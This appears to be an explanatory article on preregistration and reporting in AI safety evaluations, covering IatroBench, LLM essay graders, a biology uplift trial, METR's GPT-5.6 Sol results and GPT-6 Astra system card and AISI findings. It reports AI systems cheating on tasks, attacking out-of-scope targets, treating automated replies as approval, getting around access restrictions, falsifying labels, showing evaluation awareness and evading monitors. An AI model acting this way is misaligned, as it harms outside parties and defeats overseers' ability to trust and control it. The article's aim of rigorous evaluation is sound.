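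The 52-point gap still doesn't measure the effect of having a plan alone. Psychologists choose whether to submit a Registered Report, and they may choose it for hypotheses they doubt. Many of the 71 reports were attempts to replicate earlier findings. The format also lets reviewers improve the design and prevents the journal from rejecting a paper for a disappointing result. A researcher who files a plan without review gets neither benefit.

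### How closely psychologists follow their plans

Ordinary preregistration relies on researchers to follow the plan, and they often don't. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan* describes two studies that measured this. Van den Akker and colleagues examined 459 preregistered studies and found that more than half of the articles had added or omitted hypotheses. Claesen and colleagues read 23 preregistered papers in *Psychological Science* and found that all but two deviated from the plan, and only one disclosed every deviation.

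These deviations ranged from inconsistent terminology to changing the statistical analysis after the fact, so 21 papers out of 23 is not a rate of misconduct. Neither study can show that preregistered research is worse than other research, because nobody can count departures from a plan that was never written down.

Both studies show that a paper described as "preregistered" doesn't necessarily report the planned test. Journal editors often can't confirm that it does, either. Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton, whose standard table for reporting deviations came up earlier, surveyed 34 editors of psychology journals. On average, the editors checked whether researchers had followed their plans about 65% of the time, and 35% of them had no formal way of checking for deviations.

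*Psychological Science* had awarded 296 preregistration badges by the end of 2022. It has since dropped the badge, which a paper could earn even if its plan contained little detail. The journal now asks authors which parts of each study they registered and where they deviated from the plan. Its editor, Simine Vazire, wants reviewers to examine unregistered studies as closely as registered ones. Otherwise, she argues, researchers would have a reason not to register, because a public plan exposes their changes to criticism that others escape. A company that publishes its evaluation plans would face the same disadvantage against a competitor that publishes only results.

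### IatroBench

In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested whether language models withhold from patients medical information that they would give to doctors. In one pair of prompts, a patient whose psychiatrist has retired asks how to come off a sedative safely with ten days of pills left, and a psychiatrist asks about the same case. Gringras, a physician, registered eight hypotheses before collecting 3,600 answers from six models.

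Two AI scorers rated how much necessary information each answer left out, from 0 (nothing important) to 4 (a complete failure to engage). The main scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, followed a detailed protocol and was also one of the six models being tested. The second scorer was Gemini 3 Flash. An appendix compares the registered analyses with the ones Gringras ran.

| Registered | Run | Effect on the conclusion |
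|---|---|---|
| Claude scores every answer from the main run; pilot data excluded | 785 scores, of which 540 came from a pilot and 245 from the main run | Unknown, since over 90% of main-run answers have no such score |
| Test each model's omissions using scenario averages, without empty answers | Tested individual answers and gave empty ones the worst score | Six of six models met the criterion; under the registered test, five did |
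| Test the gap between patient and doctor for each model | Did so, and added a test of the average gap | Three of five models passed after correction; the added test gave p = 0.003 |
| Use a statistical test to compare models with more and less safety training | Described the patterns without that test | The claim of distinct failure patterns is only descriptive |
| Compare Claude's scores with physicians' and revise its instructions if agreement is low | Not run | Nobody knows whether Claude's instructions needed revising |
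| No system prompt (general instructions to the model) | A one-sentence generic prompt | Unknown |

The change in the second row depends on one model. GPT-5.2 sometimes returned no text, and its average omission score is 1.13 if those blanks count as the worst answer but 0.64 if they don't. Nearly all the blanks in the main run had used up the test's output limit, so they may reflect that limit more than any reluctance to give medical advice. Gringras had planned to exclude the blanks, and under that registered rule GPT-5.2's p-value is 0.08. A reader who saw only the final analysis would not have known about the rule.

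The missing physician check matters more. Two physicians graded 100 answers, but Claude had scored only seven of them. On those seven, Claude's average was 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. This suggests that the choice of scorer could change the findings, though it doesn't prove Claude wrong, because the physicians used the second scorer's marking guide, which is lenient towards a refusal that sends the patient somewhere useful. The choice of scorer does change the results for individual models. Claude's own answers show a gap of 0.65 points between patients and doctors when Claude scores them, but only 0.06 when Gemini does. For Llama 4, the gap is 0.38 with Claude as scorer and 0.83 with Gemini.

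The broad conclusion that models give less to patients than to doctors holds with either scorer. Averaged over five models, the gap is 0.38 points with Claude as scorer and 0.22 with Gemini (95% interval 0.10 to 0.36), although with Gemini most of it comes from Llama 4. The claim that Claude knows the answer and keeps it from the patient rests largely on Claude's scoring of itself. One pair of prompts does support it directly, since Claude included a schedule for reducing the sedative in all five answers to the psychiatrist and in none of its answers to the patient.

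### The audit of AI essay graders

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) asked 12 language models to grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Sunkavalli froze the plan before the main data collection and amended it once, after reviewers commented on the design but before calculating any main statistics. The main prediction held up well. The models differed in strictness by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, even though their grades correlated about equally well with human grades.

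Other registered predictions failed, and the abstract reports two of those failures. Sunkavalli had expected a correction for strictness to change which models ranked highest, but no change was larger than chance could explain. Sunkavalli had also expected new versions of a model to become stricter or more lenient without changing how well they agreed with humans, but agreement shifted in four of the five version changes.

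| Registered | What happened | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the models' halo effect with published figures for human graders | Used other human data, chosen before calculating the models' figures | A narrow pass, which a later check reversed |
| All 12 models grade both sets of essays | One provider withdrew a model before the English essays | Little, since the comparison of versions used only the Portuguese essays |
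| The best model is more accurate than a second human grader | True on one of four sets of English essays; the plan did not say how many were needed | Reported as not supported |
| Estimate sources of variation with a particular statistical method | Used a different method suited to a complete data set | No change reported |

The halo effect is a grader's tendency to let an overall impression of an essay influence separate marks, such as those for grammar and argument. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation that remains between those marks after allowing for the quality of the essay. The average was 0.264 for the models and 0.148 for the human graders. The difference of 0.116 exceeded the plan's threshold of 0.10 by 0.016, so the prediction passed.

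But the models had graded Portuguese essays, while the humans had graded English ones. Sunkavalli therefore had the models grade the same English essays as the humans, which took 7,700 more requests. The humans now showed the larger halo effect. On one set of essays, the models' median was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human graders. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

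An unplanned check overturned a planned result, and the check was the better comparison. Anyone who assumed the registered test was better because it was registered would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Sunkavalli reports both results, prefers the second, and considers the question open until someone registers a new test on the same essays. Sunkavalli also admits that the check was run only after the prediction had passed, and might not have been run if the prediction had clearly failed.

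Readers still have to trust Sunkavalli on two points. The deviation list includes 10 of the 33 numbered decisions in the project's log and leaves out the rest as operational. Sunkavalli also controlled the record that dates the plan, since the copy on the OSF registry was posted only after data collection.

### What a controlled test would need

In both projects, the researcher chose to register a plan, kept unusually full records and published the awkward parts, so the projects illustrate well what a plan can reveal. Neither has a comparison group, so they are poor evidence of how much difference plans make in general.

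A controlled study could give 60 teams the same budget and the same two versions of an agent, which the organisers knew behaved identically, and ask a random half of the teams to file a plan first. The organisers would then count how many teams in each half reported a difference between them. The closest study covered so far is the simulation by Thomas and colleagues, in which a rule about testing on the next model blocked about three-quarters of false findings. It tested a special protocol on simulated researchers, so it can't show how real teams behave after filing an ordinary plan.

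For a long time, AI also had few preregistered studies to learn from. When van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language, they found four papers that mentioned preregistration (*Preregistering NLP research*, 2021).

### Vague plans and bad plans

Critics of preregistration often point out that a vague plan constrains nobody, and both AI projects contain an example. Gringras registered two standards for the IatroBench control scenarios that called for caution. The average omission score should be at most 1, and the upper end of its interval at most 1.5. The result was 1.15, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.37, which misses the first standard and meets the second. Gringras reports the hypothesis as supported and discloses the miss. Sunkavalli's plan didn't specify how many sets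 of essays a model had to win, but Sunkavalli adopted the stricter reading and counted the prediction as a failure.

Disclosure solves much of this problem, since a reader who prefers the other standard can apply it. The problem is also a reason to write plans with a single decision rule, like the release rule for the invented agent.

A precise plan can still be a bad one, for instance if it specifies an unreliable scorer. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, add that even a sensible plan covers only one of many defensible combinations of choices. They recommend a multiverse analysis, in which researchers calculate the result for every reasonable combination and check whether the conclusion holds. Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment were an example. A multiverse analysis works best alongside a plan, because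 someone still has to decide which combinations are reasonable, and seeing the results first can easily bias that decision.

Reviewing plans before the experiment is a more direct way to fix bad ones. Van Miltenburg and colleagues favour Registered Reports partly because reviewers can correct a flaw before anyone runs an expensive experiment. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who supports preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart objects that early review saves computing power but takes up reviewers' time. Zeny answers that giving feedback on an early draft takes much less time than writing a full paper, and that reviewers who have already seen the plan will review the finished paper faster.

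Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that a registry can't stop a dishonest researcher, and that at some point people have to trust each other. Socart describes a problem that is probably more common than fraud. A researcher looks at some of the data, drops the hypothesis that seems to be failing and registers only the promising one. The registered test then succeeds, and readers never learn about the dropped hypothesis.

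### Research that can't predict its questions

Much AI research starts from curiosity about a model rather than from a hypothesis. Socart cites as an example a study of multilingual BERT, an early language model trained on many languages. The researchers found that what the model learned in one language carried over to others, even those with different scripts, and that it carried over best between languages with similar structures. They could hardly have listed those findings in advance. Bell and Kampman see a similar difficulty with tuning a model's settings, which most researchers regard as exploration. They suggest registering the range of settings or the method of choosing among them.

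Zeny replies that exploratory work needs no registration, and that researchers can reclassify a planned test as exploratory if it turns into something else. Van Miltenburg and colleagues agree, and advise researchers to confirm an interesting pattern on new test data.

Socart's better argument is that if registered studies earn more trust, supervisors will steer students towards hypotheses that are likely to succeed. A researcher who has publicly committed to an idea may also defend it more stubbornly. Zeny says she would welcome more confirmatory research, but that doesn't answer the worry about dull hypotheses. The worry applies less to safety evaluations, where a team can fix one headline metric and explore freely in the other arms. An exploratory finding there can also justify precautions straight away. The remaining risk is that the headline test uses up the budget for exploration.

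The dialogue also raises a problem with negative results. A researcher needs only one successful setting to show that a technique can help, but would have to try every setting to show that it never does. Safety evaluators face the same problem when they want to say that a model can't do something dangerous. A plan doesn't make that claim easier to prove, but it can fix in advance how much evaluators search.

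As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring preregistration only for confirmatory research in areas where society can tolerate little risk, such as medical or legal decision support. They think mistakes are tolerable in most NLP research because other researchers have open access to the work and soon correct them. That reasoning supports strict plans for evaluations that decide whether a company releases a powerful model, because false reassurance may do serious harm and outsiders often can't repeat the test.

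### Models that change faster than review

In a column for *AI Magazine*, computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen concluded that he could not make a case against Registered Reports. He checked the twenty top-ranked AI journals and found that none offered the format, although eighteen encouraged authors to share their code and data. He considered possible excuses, such as that AI research is mostly theoretical or already rigorous, and rejected them all. His earlier survey had found that 81% of papers at the top AI conferences were experimental.

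He accepts that the format has limits. It suits tests of a hypothesis but makes no sense for theory or the early work that produces hypotheses. The extra round of review takes time, which is a serious drawback for researchers racing to publish a new idea. Most AI conferences also have one annual deadline and one round of review, so he thinks Registered Reports belong in journals.

Delay is a bigger problem for evaluations of commercial models. Sunkavalli lost access to one model between the Portuguese and the English essays. Another became 133 points stricter on the 1,000-point scale when its provider changed versions. If reviewers take six months to approve a plan that names an exact version, the provider may have replaced that version by then.

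Preregistration without peer review avoids the wait for reviewers, and van Miltenburg and colleagues say that in their experience it adds little work to a project. However, nobody outside the team checks the plan for mistakes. For evaluations that a company repeats with every release, reviewers could instead approve the scenarios, the scorer and the decision rule once. The evaluators would then file a short plan for each new model, stating the model's exact version and any changes to the approved procedure.

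## How do safety reports on leading AI models handle the distinction?

Safety reports differ greatly in how clearly they rank their results. Some researchers register one primary outcome and label all other results. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its safety tests, may contain dozens of measures without naming a main one.

### Novices in a laboratory

The ranking is clearest in a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants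 worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous virus.

The registered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet but no AI (6.6%; p = 0.759). Success in each separate task was a secondary outcome, and the groups did not differ significantly on any of them either. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059).

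Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Quantity | Label | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | Primary | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, from the combined model | Post hoc | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
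| A typical task of this kind, from the combined model | Post hoc | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The top two rows estimate the same quantity but point in opposite directions. The observed ratio depends on just nine people, whereas the model also uses results such as cell culture, in which the AI group did better. Modelling is a reasonable way to get more out of scarce data, but the researchers turned to it after the planned analysis had proved uninformative. The 1.42 estimates a different quantity, the predicted result for a single task that nobody in the trial attempted. The shared upper limit of 2.62 is a coincidence.

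Hong and colleagues rank the results well in the abstract, where they put the primary result first and call the 1.42 "post-hoc". They are less strict in the discussion, where they write that access to AI "did improve cell culture performance". Time to success was a planned exploratory measure, and people in the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. But the difference in success rates was significant only among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (p = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for testing four tasks because, they argue, each reflects a distinct skill. Holm's correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125.

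They also present the upper limit of 2.62 as a contribution to policy, because it seems to rule out a larger average benefit. A model chosen afterwards and fitted to five tasks is weak support for that claim. They do warn against using the results to estimate the worst case, since newer models and more skilled users could do better.

The primary result also doesn't rule out that AI helped. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that, because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

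### What blinding made possible

Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted before participants began, and registered a detailed statistical plan after the start but before unblinding. The plan used the E9(R1) framework to define the primary estimand. The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions stayed in the main analysis as non-completers. The researchers also made several changes during the study.

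| Change | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An easier standard for moving on from the pipetting task | Day 2 | More people could start the later tasks |
| A lower yield required in the DNA task | Before anyone submitted a sample | The standard matched what the supplied kit could produce |
| An exact test in place of an approximate one | Before unblinding | The p-value is 0.759; the registered test would give about 0.64 |
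| The pass mark for virus production cut to a fifth | After the trial, before unblinding | More people could meet the primary outcome |

The change to the pass mark would normally be the most worrying, because it altered part of the primary outcome after participants had finished. The researchers said they had supplied too little DNA for anyone to reach the original mark reliably, so they reset it to match what their own staff could achieve.

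Blinding makes this change much easier to accept. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups, and the people who measured them did not know who had used AI. The researchers could make the task easier for everybody, but they couldn't look for a pass mark that favoured one group. A count of completions under the old mark would still be useful, because reclassifying two or three people could noticeably change a result based on nine.

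AI evaluators who compare two agents can copy this. If they hide which agent produced each transcript until the scoring rules are final, they can fix a faulty rule without knowing which agent the fix will help. Hiding labels doesn't help when the headline result is a single agent's violation rate, as in the invented example, because any looser rule lowers that rate.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

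In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
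|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR already had a rule, so 11.3 hours is the headline, and nobody had to choose among the three afterwards.

The rule still depends on evaluators catching the cheats. Suppose a model solves two of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluators catch all five cheats and 30% if they miss one. Counting cheating as failure also gives no credit for tasks the model could have solved honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate the ability of the model METR tested. Dropping the cheating runs avoids this, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR also thinks the wording of prompts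 and tasks affects how often models cheat, so the same model might have a different time horizon under stricter instructions.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The main claim about risk was therefore not based on the metric METR had set out to measure.

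Evaluators could plan for this kind of failure, for example by stating in advance that if reasonable treatments of cheating give horizons more than a factor of two apart, they will report all of them and name no headline result. METR's lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating too, in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026.

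In this case, journalists kept the main caveat in the titles of eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. However, the Transformer article also uses the 11.3-hour figure to rank Sol against two Claude models, a comparison that is hard to justify given METR's doubts about the figure.

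METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information, and METR says the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

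### The conditions behind 29.2%

AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would stay within bounds when stuck on a difficult cybersecurity exercise. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra could not reach a real system. The exercise appeared to have internet access by accident, and earlier attempts to solve it had failed. AISI counted how often Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise.

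The rates in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, differ from those in a 28 September post by AISI, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

| Account | Instructions about the internet | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 3 September | Not mentioned | 60 of 499 (12.0%) | Not given |
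| OpenAI, 3 September | Explicitly out of bounds | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | Not given |
| Help Net Security, on the 28 September post | Apparently not mentioned | 29.2% | 6.3% |

The 95% interval for the 12.0% figure (60 of 499 runs) is 9.5% to 15.2%, so chance can't explain the difference between it and 29.2%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the later figure may come from different scenarios, a different setting or a different definition of an attack. The press report doesn't explain the difference. A note from AISI reconciling the two figures would be a useful entry in an amendment trail.

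The wording of the instructions made a larger difference. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra's rate fell from 12.0% to 0.4%. The title of Help Net Security's article fits the runs with this more explicit instruction, since Astra still attacked in two of them. But the article's only rate for Astra, 29.2%, apparently comes from runs without the instruction. A reader who combines the title and the number will conclude that Astra ignored a clear prohibition in nearly a third of runs.

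A headline for this result therefore has to carry several conditions:

> In simulated cybersecurity exercises, with its cyber classifiers off and no explicit ban on using the internet, GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The title on AISI's blog, "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", mentions the simulations but not that the classifiers were missing. This matters to customers because the standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour.

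The harness also influenced Astra's choices. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. Changing the reply to a plain "no" would be a good diagnostic variant, because it would show how many attacks depended on that apparent permission.

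AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra frequently considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. AISI adds that models from other developers have wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before acting out of bounds. During one of AISI's own cyber evaluations, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI gives the conditions near the start of its account of that incident: seven models, 122 runs, open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers turned off.

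### A prediction that failed

For another cyber test, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network without a planted route to compromise, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. As with Chaudhary's failed hypothesis, the wrong prediction makes it more credible that AISI made it before seeing the results.

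Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the older Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, with one more run lost to an infrastructure fault. Counting the lost run as a failure would make the record 11 of 12, which hardly matters because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A set-up error matters more because it gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. As a result, the test measured their ability to take over a network after a partial breach instead of their ability to break in from outside. AISI disclosed the error, described the result accordingly and plans to test the two starting positions separately. The runs are still useful as evidence of what an attacker could do after getting that far, though AISI could have called them invalid.

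Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits on the results. The models' safeguards were off, no human security team was defending the network, and one common Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons. Engadget's title mentions none of these, and its "five hours" is the time of the fastest of 12 runs, while the median was 15.4 hours. The fastest run cost about $50 and the median run $168. Engadget's article gives the median figures, but a defender who sees only the title will expect attacks to be about three times as fast as they typically were.

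### What readers can learn from a system card

OpenAI describes its test settings in some detail in the GPT-6 Astra card. In one set of tests, Astra works in simulated office software where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions make mistakes more likely. OpenAI gives results with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask the user for approval.

| Share of runs with a misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
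|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the confirmation policy (default for users) | 8.0% | 3.0% |

In the row without the policy, Sol's rate is 5.5 times Astra's, which better reflects the models themselves. In the row with the policy, the ratio is 2.7, and this is the comparison that matters to a customer. OpenAI labels the default, so readers can tell which row describes the product.

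It is less clear which measures OpenAI had planned. It names a primary metric for some groups of tests, but not for the card as a whole or for its claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. OpenAI says it built several alignment tests after Astra had finished training. In one of these, a model meets a warning or an access restriction during office work. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The timing means Astra could not have trained on the test, but it leaves open whether OpenAI had settled the tasks and scoring before seeing how Astra performed.

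Another test gave a model extremely hard cyber tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. According to the card, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement reports a 48% rate for Sol on what appears to be the same test. The difference may come from the effort setting, as with Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores. Astra's rate is zero in both documents, so Sol attacked more often in either case, but a journalist could accurately quote either figure for Sol.

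In the card's opening summary, OpenAI writes that Astra is stronger than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The AISI result concerns this same behaviour, but it appears in the body of the card and not in the summary. At that time, OpenAI reported no comparable rate for Sol. AISI later found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be true, because the two sets of tests put the models in different situations. Socket, a software security company, sensibly concludes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but that this doesn't establish that it will respect its scope everywhere.

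The summary also includes unfavorable results. OpenAI reports there that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor and that the model could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

### Tests made from older models' mistakes

Some comparisons in the card favour the new model because of how the questions were chosen. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around cases where existing models did not yet give ideal answers, and its factual accuracy test uses conversations where users of earlier models had reported errors.

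Suppose an old and a new model are equally good, and each gives a bad answer to 100 of 1,000 prompts, with 20 of those prompts in common. If the developer makes a test from the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 80%. A test made from the new model's failures would give the reverse. (If some failures are just bad luck, the old model will do somewhat better than 0% on a second try.)

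OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use. That warning covers the level of the scores, but readers could still treat the gap between the models as a fair comparison. OpenAI is more explicit about its jailbreak test, which measures resistance to prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. It explains that earlier models' lower scores are expected because it designed the prompts to defeat those models. Half the prompts also came from an attacking program that had supplied none of Astra's training data, which guards against a different problem.

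OpenAI's test of whether agents follow improper instructions on a simulated message board may have the same bias as Anthropic's blackmail prompts, which were tuned on Claude. OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised the test to elicit this behaviour, so it is an exploratory arm by the definitions used here. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If OpenAI revised the test until it elicited the behaviour from Sol, part of that gap comes from the revisions.

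The card's best candidate for a headline result avoids most of this selection. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had both models produce the next turn of each, and used a monitor to flag misaligned behaviour. Astra received 34 flags at the second-highest severity level, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Neither model received any at the highest level. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

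OpenAI also reports diagnostics for this result. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In tasks where neither model showed such awareness, the reduction was about 57%. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, which is not visible in the overall count. OpenAI describes the simulation as a signal about risk inside the company and not a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ.

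Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, was more cautious about its own results. It had three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at another. Apollo therefore does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

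### The card's change log

OpenAI dates each revision in a log at the top of the card. The log has six entries between 9 and 29 September 2026. It shows that something changed and usually why, but it falls short of an amendment trail.

On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks to correct a misconfiguration. The entry recording this change doesn't include the old scores or describe the misconfiguration, so readers without a copy of the original card couldn't tell whether the scores had risen or fallen. On 9 September, OpenAI removed a chart about models that reason about how they will be graded, "to reduce confusion". The chart may well have been confusing, but OpenAI could have preserved the record by moving it to an appendix with an explanation.

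OpenAI handled its updated alignment tests better. It left a note in the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, which avoids silently replacing one version with the other. Astra also scored 100% on a public cyber benchmark, and OpenAI said clearly that it suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the material in training. OpenAI then built a private benchmark from 20 newer security flaws and gave it a separate name that includes the flaws' dates. Readers can see that the new test came after the perfect score and that each of its cases is worth five percentage points.

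Changes since the previous model's card are harder to follow, because OpenAI mentions each one where it comes up instead of listing them together. It now tracks 11 categories of misaligned behaviour instead of six. It dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them, and it renamed a measure of models gaming their oversight. It also warns against comparing scores across cards, since policies, graders and datasets change. A single table marking every test as new, changed, unchanged or dropped would let a reader quickly check whether OpenAI had dropped an unfavourable measure.

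### What the rules require

The most detailed reporting requirements are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories send the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" on severe risks. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to those risks and describe how the developer ran and scored each test and elicited the model's abilities. The developer must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks of the fully elicited model, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

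Requiring a developer to report all relevant results makes it harder to hide the bad ones, and requiring random samples stops it from showing only the transcripts it prefers. A signatory that updates its Model Report must add a changelog, with a version number and date, that describes how and why the report changed.

That changelog is close to an amendment log, but it records changes to the report rather than to the evaluation plan, so a developer that rewrites its scoring rule before submitting the first version has nothing to log. The Code also doesn't require developers to specify a headline metric in advance. Outsiders may not be able to see the changelog, because the full reports go to the AI Office and developers may publish only a summary.

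California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. If they materially change their general safety framework, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This law also has no such requirement for changes to the plan for an individual test.

Voluntary standards can require more detail. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological tests, gives developers a three-page template for reporting what a test measures, how they ran it and how its results affected their decisions. A developer could add three lines to such a template without revealing anything dangerous: the main measure, the date it settled on that measure, and the date of the first scored run.
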